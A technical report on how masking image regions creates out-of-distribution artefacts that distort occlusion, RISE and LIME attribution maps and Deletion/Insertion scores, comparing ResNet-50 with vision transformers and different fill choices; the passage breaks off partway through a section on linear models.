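# Out-of-distribution artefacts from occluding image regions, and whether classifier confidence can filter them out

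## Explaining an image classifier by hiding parts of the image

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. The output doesn't include the reasons for a prediction, so one family of methods looks for them by hiding part of the picture, running the classifier again and measuring how the probabilities change. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 methods that use this idea, for images and other kinds of data. For images, the usual result is an attribution map, which gives each pixel or region a score meant to reflect how much it contributed to the prediction.

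In an early example, Zeiler and Fergus (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013) slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" as long as the ball stayed in view. The drop suggests that the face carried the evidence for the breed, but the square may also have lowered the probability by itself, because the training data probably contained very few photographs with a flat grey block in the middle. The size of the drop alone is not enough to distinguish these two causes.

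### Logits, probabilities and confidence

For an image $x$, the network first computes one unbounded number per class, the logit $z_c(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}$$

The resulting probabilities are positive and sum to 1, so the probability of "dog" can fall because its own logit fell or because another class's logit rose.

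Two numbers from this output matter for masked images, which are copies of an image with some regions replaced by a fill. The target-class probability is $p_c(x)$ for the class $c$ under explanation, whether or not $c$ is the most probable class. Confidence is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class, $\max_k p_k(x)$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this maximum as a simple score for spotting errors and unfamiliar inputs, but warned that it is a poor direct measure of how sure one should be. The literature uses these terms loosely. For instance, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, call the target-class probability a "confidence score".

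On an intact photograph the two numbers usually coincide, because people mostly ask for an explanation of the top class. On a masked image they can come apart. The logits below are invented, for a classifier with only three classes:

| Image | Logits: dog, tennis ball, crossword puzzle | Probability of "dog" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5, 3, 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 (dog) |
| Face hidden, "dog" logit falls | 2, 3, 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 (tennis ball) |
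| Face hidden, "crossword" logit rises | 5, 3, 6 | 0.26 | 0.71 (crossword puzzle) |

In the second row, the mask removed evidence for the dog. In the third, it removed nothing that affected the "dog" logit, but the fill added evidence for a class that isn't in the image. The probability of "dog" and the confidence are almost the same in both rows, so only the predicted class hints at the difference.

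In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, labelled the results "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they had removed.

### Evidence effect and artefact effect

A classifier learns from a finite sample of images. Zeiler and Fergus trained theirs on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. The training distribution consists of all the images that the same collection process could have produced, each with its probability. An image is in-distribution if it looks like another draw from that distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Nobody can write this distribution down for photographs, so in practice whether an image is OOD has to be estimated, and the answer is a matter of degree. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution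 Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) stresses that random masking produces some images close to the training data, some far from it, and others in between.

A convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels. As Jain and colleagues point out, the grid cannot have a hole in it, so the hidden region has to be filled with something. Common fills are black, grey, the dataset mean, a blurred copy of the region, random noise, and content painted in by a generative model. They differ in how foreign the result looks, and none of them is equivalent to removing the region.

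The change in prediction therefore has two parts. The evidence effect is the part due to the information that the mask removed. The artefact effect is the part due to the mask's own appearance. One way to make the split exact is to imagine an ideal prediction $v$, the average output of the classifier over all natural images that agree with the photograph on its visible pixels. Write $f$ for the target-class probability and $x_m$ for the masked image. Then

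$$f(x) - f(x_m) = \underbrace{[f(x) - v]}_{\text{evidence effect}} + \underbrace{[v - f(x_m)]}_{\text{artefact effect}}$$

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list this $v$ as the "conditional value", one of several definitions of a prediction without certain features. Covert and colleagues argue that it is the only definition consistent with the standard axioms of probability. It can't be computed for photographs, because that would require a sample of everything that could plausibly lie behind the grey square. An experimenter can observe the left-hand side but neither term on the right. The artefact term can also be negative, because a fill that happens to resemble the target class raises that class's probability and hides a real loss of evidence.

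In some cases, the artefact can be distinguished from the effect of removing evidence. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out regions away from the tumour changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Unless the surrounding tissue carried more evidence than expected, nearly all of that change is an artefact.

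Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that, without retraining the classifier on masked images, one cannot tell whether its performance drops because the removed pixels were informative or because the masked images fall outside the training distribution. The second effect can be very large. When a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet image were replaced with a constant, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 0.5% of the images correctly, while one trained on such images classified 63.53% correctly.

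### Occlusion, RISE and LIME

Covert and colleagues describe every method in this family by three choices: how it removes features, which model output it measures, and how it summarises the results. Sliding-patch occlusion, RISE and LIME differ mainly in how they summarise the results, because all three measure the target-class probability and a user can swap the fill in any of them.

Sliding-patch occlusion is the procedure from the Pomeranian example. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability itself against the position of the square. The more common version takes the difference from the intact image, so that the score of a patch $P$ is

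$$\phi_P = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus P})$$

where $x_{\setminus P}$ is the image with the fill in place of $P$. A positive score means that hiding the patch lowered the probability. The size of the patch is a free choice and alters the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares six sizes from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels and settles on 35×35 as a trade-off between sharpness and smoothness. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 64×64 window that moved 8 pixels at a time, which on a 224×224 image comes to 441 positions if the window stays inside the frame.

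Each of these scores comes from a single masked image, so any artefact in that image directly affects the map. The method also hides only one patch at a time. Sarpong and Commey note that it measures what a patch adds when everything else is visible and ignores all other combinations of visible patches. If either of a dog's two ears is enough to identify it, hiding one ear may not change the classifier's output, so both ears get a low score.

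RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides many regions at once, at random. Let $M$ be a random mask that equals 1 at visible pixels and 0 at hidden ones, so that the pixelwise product $x \odot M$ is the image with its hidden pixels set to zero. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the expected target-class probability given that the pixel is visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

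Masks that hide $\lambda$ drop out of this average, and the others keep their relative probabilities. The conditional probability of a particular mask $m$ is therefore $m(\lambda)\,P[M=m] / P[M(\lambda)=1]$. Substituting this gives a sum over all possible masks, far too many to evaluate, and RISE estimates the sum from $N$ sampled ones:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

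RISE adds up the masks, weighting each by the probability the classifier gave the target class for the masked image, and corrects for how often each pixel is visible. It does not subtract the result from the prediction on the intact image, so a pixel's score means little alone and is only useful for comparison with other pixels' scores.

The masks start as 7×7 grids in which each cell is visible with probability 0.5. RISE enlarges each grid to slightly more than the size of the image by smooth interpolation, then crops it at a random offset so that the cell borders fall in different places. Petsiuk and colleagues did not mask pixels independently because scattered single-pixel changes can swing a classifier's output much as adversarial noise does, and because the number of possible masks would be enormous. The interpolation also softens the edges, so the masks take values between 0 and 1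 and the conditional expectation holds only approximately. They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. On average, half of each masked image is dark, which takes it much further from an ordinary photograph than one grey square does.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the masked images. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide the picture into superpixels, contiguous patches of similar pixels. A binary vector $z'$ then describes each masked copy $z$, with 1 for a superpixel left as it was and 0 for one turned grey. LIME draws many such vectors, obtains $f(z)$ for each, and looks for a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ that minimises

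$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

The term $\Omega$ limits the number of superpixels with a non-zero weight to $K$. In practice, LIME selects the $K$ superpixels using Lasso, a regression method that sets most weights to zero, and then refits their weights by least squares. The fitted weights $w$ are the attribution map.

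LIME already gives masked images unequal weight. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the masked copy and the original grows, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. But $D$ is the distance from one photograph, not from the training distribution. A copy with a single conspicuous grey patch can be close to the original and still resemble nothing in the training data.

### Deletion and Insertion

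Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two now-standard scores, deletion and insertion, for comparing attribution maps without relying on human judgement. Deletion starts from the intact image and sets a fixed number of pixels to a constant value at each step, beginning with the highest-scoring ones. The target-class probability is measured after each step and plotted against the fraction of pixels removed, and the score is the area under this curve. A good map should make the probability drop sharply early on, so a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

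The two scores use different fills for a reason that bears directly on artefacts. When pixels appear on a constant canvas, the shape of the revealed region can itself act as evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region that a classifier may label "balloon" with high probability. A blurred canvas has no sharp edges and makes this less severe. For Deletion they kept the constant fill, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings, and the aim of Deletion is to make the prediction fail as fast as possible. On ImageNet with ResNet-50 they obtained these values:

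| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.1421 | 0.6618 |
| Grad-CAM (uses the network's gradients) | 0.1232 | 0.6766 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 |

These scores vary between implementations. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, reran RISE with the same mask settings and got 0.0988 for Deletion and 0.6582 for Insertion, but could not find the cause of the difference. His Insertion score for RISE is lower than the original score for every method in the table, including the sliding window. A difference of a few hundredths is therefore meaningful only when the same code produced both scores. Both metrics also run the classifier on masked images, so they mix the evidence effect with the artefact effect, as the maps do.

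### Where a filter would go

Qiu and colleagues lay out the procedure that occlusion, RISE and LIME share: generate masks, apply them to the image, run the classifier on each masked image, and combine the masks and predictions into a map. In the standard version every masked image enters the last step as if it were an ordinary photograph. A filter sits just before that step. It gives each masked image $x_i$ a score for how familiar it looks and passes on only those on the right side of a threshold $\tau$. If the score is confidence, the rule is to keep $x_i$ when

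$$\max_k p_k(x_i) \geq \tau$$

Filtering by classifier confidence takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier has already computed the probabilities. It requires no second model and no access to the network's internals. Qiu and colleagues mention thresholding as the intuitive solution but reject it because it treats all images that pass as equally good and because users may find the threshold too hard to tune. They prefer to keep every masked image and multiply its prediction by an inlier score, a number from 0 to 1 that serves as a proxy for the probability that the image is in-distribution.

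Both of those objections assume that the score ranks masked images in roughly the right order, which confidence is not guaranteed to do. In the invented example with three classes, the image that had only lost its evidence for "dog" had a confidence of 0.67, and the image that the fill had made look like a crossword puzzle had 0.71, so a threshold of 0.7 would discard the first and keep the second.

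## How the mask itself changes the prediction

The crossword puzzle in that example comes from a real pattern of errors, and the errors begin in the first layer of the network.

### What a convolutional layer computes around a patch

Each of the small filters in a convolutional layer is a square of $K \times K$ weights. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Hide-and-Seek*, which describes a way of training networks on partly hidden images, distinguish three cases. Write $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the colour of a visible pixel, $\mathbf{w}_i$ for the filter's weights at that pixel and $\mathbf{v}$ for the colour of the fill:

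| Position of the filter | Output |
|---|---|
| Entirely over visible pixels | $\sum_i \mathbf{w}_i^\top \mathbf{x}_i$ |
| Entirely over the patch | $\sum_i \mathbf{w}_i^\top \mathbf{v}$ |
| Across the boundary | $\sum_{m\,\in\,\text{visible}} \mathbf{w}_m^\top \mathbf{x}_m + \sum_{n\,\in\,\text{hidden}} \mathbf{w}_n^\top \mathbf{v}$ |

The masked image matches the original photograph outside the patch and has a single constant value inside it, so the patch is perfectly flat. Clear skies and white walls are nearly as flat, but they still have some noise and shading.

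At the patch's boundary, a filter combines pixels from the photograph and the fill. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour gives 0.03 on fur with neighbouring brightness values of 0.52 and 0.55. Where the 0.55 pixel has a black patch on its right, the filter gives −0.55, about eighteen times as large in magnitude. A square patch adds four straight edges and four right-angled corners to the image, and later layers combine edges and corners into shapes.

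Singh and colleagues recommend filling with the dataset mean $\mu$, because a filter's average output over the training data equals its output on a patch of that colour. But this holds only on average and only for the first layer. Suppose a filter outputs +5 on half of all natural patches and −5 on the other half, averaging 0. The network then usually replaces negative values with zero, which raises the average on natural patches to 2.5 but leaves the output on the mean-coloured patch at 0. The match is even looser where a filter overlaps the mask's boundary, because it would require replacing the visible pixels with their average too.

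Singh and colleagues also expected the sharp transitions to matter little because the filters are much smaller than the patches, but that depends on the patch size. ResNet-50's first filters are 7×7 pixels. Such a filter touches an isolated 16×16 patch at 484 positions and straddles the boundary at 384 of them (79%). For a 56×56 patch, the size in their example, it straddles the boundary at 1,344 of 3,844 positions (35%).

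In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) set a central square to zero at every layer of ResNet-50 and found a line of high activation along the top of the square after the first residual block. They hypothesize that the abrupt jump to zero triggers the filters that respond to edges.

The patch loses its outline deeper in the network. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Designing BERT for Convolutional Networks*, point out that a convolution centred on a zeroed pixel gives a non-zero output as soon as its window covers one visible pixel. Each layer therefore shrinks the zeroed area from all sides. The first stage of ResNet-50 works at a quarter of the image's resolution, so a 16×16 patch covers at most 4×4 positions there. Two 3×3 convolutions are enough to overwrite them all, leaving nothing in the network to mark the region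 as missing.

### Patterns that resemble real classes

A single patch adds a few edges, but many patches on a regular grid form a recognizable pattern. For example, a 224×224 image divides into a 14×14 grid of 16×16-pixel squares, and blacking out a random half of them produces a pattern that looks much like a crossword.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested how much this matters by hiding more and more of each ImageNet image in black, either at random or in order of saliency, which here means how relevant a region is to the correct class. They compared square patches with two kinds of irregular segments that follow the contours of the picture. The numbers below are the area under the curve of ResNet-50's accuracy against the fraction of regions hidden, so a higher number means that accuracy held up better:

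| Regions | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift segments | 0.395 | 0.124 | 0.767 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.347 | 0.200 | 0.657 |
| 16×16 squares | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |

When the hidden regions are squares, hiding them in random order causes far more errors than hiding the most salient first, although it spares more of the relevant pixels at each step. If lost evidence were the main cause of the errors, hiding the most salient regions first should do the most damage, as it does with irregular segments. Balasubramanian and Feizi's explanation is that scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, whereas the most salient squares tend to form one block. When they ran the same network in a way that kept hidden pixels out of the convolutions, hiding the most salient squares first did more damage (0.484, against 0.577 for random order).

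Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, use the same explanation for an odd result in comparisons of attribution methods. In tests like Deletion, accuracy should fall faster when pixels are erased in the order set by an attribution map than when they are erased at random. For most of the methods they discuss, it eventually falls more slowly, and they suspect that random erasing adds confusing patterns. They also warn that filling with grey, the average colour, is not necessarily neutral, because grey pixels can still form meaningful shapes.

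The outline of a mask can reveal the object it hides. A black mask in the exact shape of a pair of sunglasses looks a lot like sunglasses. To measure this effect, Balasubramanian and Feizi hid the main object in each image, then repeated the test with the mask broken into four pieces and moved to opposite corners, which kept the hidden area the same but destroyed the outline. For sunglasses and obelisks, hiding the object in black or grey reduced accuracy much less than their own technique did. An experimenter would conclude that the network relies on the background, when it may be responding to the silhouette. The opposite error also occurs. Under a black mask, ResNet-50 often labelled the prairie grouse a black grouse, and the bee-eater, a small colourful bird, a kite or vulture.

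However, a rise in a class's probability under a mask is not always an artefact. *What is Missing?* (2026) measured how the final-layer channels of several image classifiers respond to pasting in the patches that activate them least. For most channels, the activation differed significantly from the activation with random patches, which means that these channels encode the absence of something. Hiding a region can therefore raise a class's score by removing evidence against that class, which is part of the evidence effect.

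### Dropping tokens from a vision transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) can process an image with a region missing, so the region needs no fill. The model cuts a 224×224 image into 196 squares of 16×16 pixels and converts each into a token, a vector that also encodes the square's position. Self-attention layers then update each token with a weighted mix of all the others. Because these layers accept any number of tokens, Jain and colleagues remove a region by deleting its tokens before the first of these layers. The remaining tokens keep their original positions, and no filter crosses the region's boundary.

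The method can only remove whole tokens, so Jain and colleagues drop every square that a region touches, which removes slightly more than intended. The positions of the remaining tokens also show where the gaps are, so a network could in principle still respond to the shape of the missing area. Standard training always supplies all 196 tokens, so an image with 98 tokens is also unlike the training images. Whether this disturbs the predictions has to be tested experimentally.

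### Missingness bias in ResNet-50 and ViT-S

Jain and colleagues ran these experiments and named the problem. They compared ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, to ViT-S, a small vision transformer with 22 million, on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. They removed 16×16 patches step by step, blacking them out for ResNet-50 and dropping the tokens for ViT-S. The order was either random, most salient first or least salient first. They used a saliency map from a ResNet-50 to set the order for both networks, so that each lost the same patches.

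Their first measure, class entropy, concerns all the images together. If $q_c$ is the share of images that the network assigns to class $c$, then

$$H = -\sum_c q_c \ln q_c$$

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are about equally common in the validation set, so the entropy of an accurate classifier's predicted classes across that set is near $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. If a classifier put every image in one class, the entropy would be 0. ResNet-50's entropy fell sharply as black patches covered more of each image. With a random half of each image hidden, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". ViT-S's predictions remained spread roughly uniformly across the classes. Lost evidence alone would make a classifier err more often, but would not obviously concentrate its errors in classes such as "maze".

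Jain and colleagues mostly plot their results as curves, but Balasubramanian and Feizi give numbers for the same quantity, class entropy, on ResNet-50. Averaged over all fractions hidden, it was 2.57 for random black squares and 4.99 for random Quickshift segments. This again suggests that the grid is a major cause.

ResNet-50's individual predictions were just as unstable. They soon changed in all three removal orders, even when the least salient patches went first and the object was mostly intact. ViT-S's predictions often stayed the same with large parts of the image removed. Jain and colleagues call their saliency scores a rough heuristic, and some of the patches they removed early probably held useful background. Losing that background could explain some of the changes in ResNet-50's predictions, but not why ViT-S's predictions changed much less when the same patches were removed.

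They also used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, to check whether the new predictions were related to the original ones. The distance between two class names in the hierarchy roughly measures how related they are. Once a quarter of the image was black (49 of the 196 patches), ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones. ViT-S still gave related predictions, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

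The pattern held for ResNet-18, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial noise. It also held for fills of the mean colour, a random colour or random pixels, and more weakly for blur. It held for patches from 14×14 to 56×56 pixels, but was weaker for the largest, as expected from the count of straddling filter positions. Jain and colleagues also removed the people from 21,634 images in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each, and compared the labels for everything else. The labels changed more for ResNet-50 than for ViT-S.

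This comparison changes both the architecture and the way of removing patches. An appendix separates their effects by testing ViT-S with blacked-out pixels. On all three measures, the blacked-out ViT-S had far less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. So a good part of the advantage comes from the transformer itself rather than the absence of a fill. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite similar findings from earlier work, in which vision transformers retained up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image randomly blacked out.

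The effect of the mask also depends on how the classifier was trained. Jain and colleagues trained their networks with only random crops and horizontal flips. When they retrained ResNet-50 with a random 50% of the patches blacked out, its predictions changed far less under masking than before, while the same change barely affected ViT-S. Many newer training recipes already paste grey areas into the images. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that a ResNet-50 trained this way lost much less accuracy under masking, though it still relied on the outline of the mask for some classes. The original result therefore applies to a convolutional network trained without masked images, and a given classifier today may be considerably less biased.

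### What the bias does to explanations

To see the effect on attribution maps, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000 masked copies per image and eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they took the top-scoring patches from the two maps and computed the Jaccard similarity, the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. The choice of colour has nothing to do with what the photograph shows, so the maps should agree. For ResNet-50, they agreed barely more than randomly generated maps did. For ViT-S with dropped tokens, the agreement is perfect only because no colour is involved, so it doesn't show that the maps are correct.

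They then applied the top-k ablation test, which is similar to Deletion. It hides the highest-scoring patches and counts how many predictions stay the same. For each network, they compared four maps: the network's own LIME map, one from a network of the same design trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, hiding patches changed predictions at about the same rate with all four maps. On ViT-S, the network's own map changed the most predictions, followed by the map from the other seed, while the random and ResNet maps changed few.

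The ResNet-50 result could mean that its LIME maps are no better than chance, or that they are good but the test can't detect it because hiding almost any set of patches flips the prediction. After ResNet-50 was retrained on masked images, its own map came out ahead, which shows that the test can work once the bias is gone. But the retrained network also produced new maps, so this doesn't show how good the old ones were.

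Other methods besides LIME have this problem. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) searched for the smallest mask that destroys a prediction. They warned that the search can find masks that exploit quirks of the network and are "not representative of natural perturbations". When Jain and colleagues ran this method on ResNet-50 with black patches, its masks did no better than random ones in the ablation test.

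The correct attribution map for a real network is unknown. *AttributionLab* (2023) therefore uses controlled networks whose true attributions are known in advance, and simulates unpredictable behaviour on unseen inputs. In this simulation, Insertion, Deletion and a related score deviated significantly from the ground truth, and Insertion ranked attribution methods in a different order.

### Recent measurements

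Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly tests ResNets and vision transformers, and the effect still appears. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) repeats the basic comparison on example images that ViTs with dropped tokens classify correctly and ResNet-50 misclassifies. These examples illustrate the effect but don't measure how often it occurs.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) tested ResNet and ViT classifiers on photographs and medical images by hiding an eighth of the image regions. Hiding the regions its method marked as relevant to the task lowered accuracy more than hiding random ones, except with ResNet on a set of skin images. On a finer 56×56 grid, hiding random regions sometimes lowered accuracy more, which the authors take as a sign of distribution shift. Balasubramanian and Feizi saw the same reversal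 with small squares.

A similar anomaly appears in chest X-rays. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports Deletion scores, where lower is better, of 0.332 for Grad-CAM and 0.309 for a random map. But in the same experiment, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the doctor-marked abnormality in 26.8% of cases, compared with 3.0% for the random map. Grad-CAM's worse Deletion score isn't proof of an artefact, because Grad-CAM might locate the abnormality without reflecting how the classifier works. Still, the mismatch means the Deletion test needs other support before anyone relies on it.

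The most worrying result for transformers comes from Sridhar and colleagues, who used a ViT for the brain scan that was misdiagnosed. Across many scans, black patches biased this ViT towards predicting "healthy", even when the patches avoided the centre of the image, where a tumour was most likely. The bias grew with the fraction hidden. Black is common in brain scans, so a familiar fill colour evidently does not prevent this bias. The ViT-S result for blacked-out regions on ImageNet therefore does not carry over to every task. The brain scan task has only a few classes, none of which looks like a crossword, so the artefact is a drift towards one ordinary diagnosis, which is much harder to notice. Sridhar and colleagues measure the drift with the KL divergence between class frequencies before and after masking, and propose a small correction to the outputs, MCal, to reduce it.

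### Model priors and random seeds

So far this report has treated the artefact as a kind of measurement error. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object to masked inputs for a different reason. They first concede that, for one trained network and one masked input, there is no ambiguity about what caused a drop, because the experimenter replaced some features and that changed the output. Asking what would have happened if masked inputs had been in-distribution means asking about a different network with different training data.

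Hase and colleagues argue that explanations computed from a network's predictions on unfamiliar inputs are "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect. Training data constrain a network's predictions mainly on inputs that resemble the data. On unfamiliar inputs, the predictions depend much more on the random starting weights, the order of the training examples and technical settings such as regularisation strength. An explanation computed from these predictions partly describes those factors, but someone who reads that a region was important assumes that this reflects what the network learned from its data about evidence for and against a class.

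Their example is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a judgement, an experimenter replaces the word with a mask token and measures the change in the prediction. The mask token never occurred in the training data, so the model's prediction for it depends largely on the random values the model started with. Yet every explanation subtracts this same prediction from the one for the original word. The final step of Deletion has the same weakness, because by then every photograph is the same blank image.

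In experiments on text, Hase and colleagues trained some models normally and others on additional copies of each input with 50–95% of the words removed. The second group was up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on inputs with missing words, and on average 0.7 points less accurate on ordinary ones. The extra training also changed the explanation scores a lot, including one that measures how far the model's probability for its original answer falls when the supposedly important words are removed. On a question-answering dataset, with the same random search used to find important words, this score was 55.8 for normally trained models and 31.6 for those also trained on inputs with missing words. Hase and colleagues conclude that the score is easier to raise on unfamiliar inputs, where it takes less to push a prediction to an extreme.

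The experiment shows that explanation scores depend heavily on whether the masked inputs are familiar, but it is weaker evidence for the claim about seeds and priors because it doesn't isolate their contribution. Training on incomplete texts also teaches a model to cope with them, so it changes what the model has learned as well as removing an accidental effect. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the random seed affects predictions on ordinary inputs too. In the ablation test on ViT-S, the network's own map beat the map from another seed, even though the test used no fill. Two seeds produce two different networks, so some dependence on the seed is legitimate. The objection must be that unfamiliar inputs make this dependence much larger.

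*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes several classifiers built for a simple dataset with two features. All had a test accuracy of at least 99.5%, but they behaved differently on combinations of features that never appeared in the data. Shapley values, which score a feature by averaging its contribution over different sets of other features, differed between the classifiers when the calculation used those combinations. The classifiers were deliberately built to disagree, so the experiment shows that such differences are possible, not that they are common in image classifiers.

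### Whether it matters that the behaviour is real

Hase and colleagues' concession leaves room for a defence of masking. A network is a fixed function, and its output for a masked photograph is as real as any other. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* defends its own method along these lines. The method "explains a fixed predictor under an explicit background intervention", without claiming that one background is correct or estimating what a retrained model could learn. The paper presents this as an advantage for auditing systems already in use. Sarpong and Commey disagree. They write that if a network was never trained on masked images, its behaviour on them is "extrapolation, not interpretation".

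*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives an example in a toy network. The experiment edited the network's internal activations, not an image, but the same reasoning applies to occlusion. Adding the average difference between the two classes to the activations for a class B input switched the network's decision to class A, but only because it activated a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural input. Moving the edited activations back into the range of natural class A examples deactivated the unit and reversed the switch. The network really did change its decision, but through a mechanism that plays no part in how it recognises class A.

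The defence therefore works for some questions. If a security camera's software will have to process images with black bars or dirt on the lens, an auditor should measure how it responds to black regions, and "crossword puzzle" is a useful finding. The defence works less well for attribution maps, which are supposed to explain why the network gave a particular label to an intact photograph. The intact photograph had no black squares, so a mechanism that only black squares activate cannot be part of the reason.

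Even for audits, the result depends on the fill as much as on the network. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* acknowledges this and recommends that users report how sensitive their results are to the choice of background. By that standard, the eight LIME maps of one photograph in Jain and colleagues' experiment could all be accurate, each for its own fill colour, but someone who saw only one could not tell that the other seven differed.

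## What to put in place of the hidden region

The fill colour alone can change a LIME map, so the choice of fill needs a justification. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) say that a fill should remove the information in the hidden region and keep the masked image close to the training distribution. A black square removes the content but creates an image unlike any training photograph. Blur avoids the hard edges but leaves a lot of information behind. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 correctly classified photographs across the whole image, and ResNet-50 still gave the correct class an average probability of 0.32.

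The two demands conflict because the parts of a photograph depend on each other. A patch of fur is usually next to more fur, and rails usually lead to a train or more rails. A fill that looks natural has to match its surroundings, so it will tend to repeat whatever can be inferred from them about the hidden content. A fill chosen without looking at the surroundings avoids this problem but rarely fits the image.

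*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) distinguishes fills drawn from the marginal distribution of the hidden pixels, which ignores the visible ones, from fills drawn from the conditional distribution, which takes them into account. Pasting in the same region from a random training image is a marginal fill. The pasted pixels are real, but they may show part of a bathroom in the middle of a dog. A fixed colour is a cruder version that replaces the whole distribution with one value, such as the mean, and the average of a million photographs doesn't look like any of them. Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional definitions of a missing feature agree only if the features are independent, which the regions of a photograph never are.

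The fill also matters more than most other settings. Blücher et al. hid random regions and averaged the probability of the original class over all fractions of the image hidden. Changing the fill typically changed this average by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

### Rankings that change with the fill

Picard and colleagues tested how much the choice of fill affects which attribution method scores best. They computed Deletion and Insertion scores for more than 15 methods with eleven fills, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet validation images. Two fills were noise, either uniform or Gaussian. Five were single colours: zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour, and the mean colour of the image itself. Two shuffled pixels, either across the whole image or locally. The last two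 split the image into waves of different frequencies and scrambled either their strengths or their positions. The comparison covered about 14,000 explanations for ResNet-50 and another 6,000 for a vision transformer.

Under Deletion, the ranking changed substantially from fill to fill on both networks. Blücher and colleagues give a small example that compares three methods by hiding the most influential regions first. Integrated Gradients, which sums the network's gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, ranked first when the fill came from other training images and last when a generative model produced it. Anyone who wants a new method to win can therefore choose a fill that favours it, even unintentionally.

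As a remedy, Blücher's group proposed the symmetric relevance gain, which combines the result of hiding the most influential regions first with the result of hiding the least influential first. It gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of masking. When Picard and colleagues tried it with 12 attribution methods and 10 fills, the rankings changed again. They suspect that the original test lacked fills that remove a lot of information.

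### A linear model with two features

Picard and colleagues show that the instability occurs even in a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where attribution methods reduce to short formulas. Saliency (the plain gradient) and SmoothGrad (the average gradient over noisy copies of the input) both give feature $i$ the score $w_i$. Occlusion with a zero fill gives $w_i x_i$, and Gradient-Input, Integrated Gradients and RISE rank the features in the same order.

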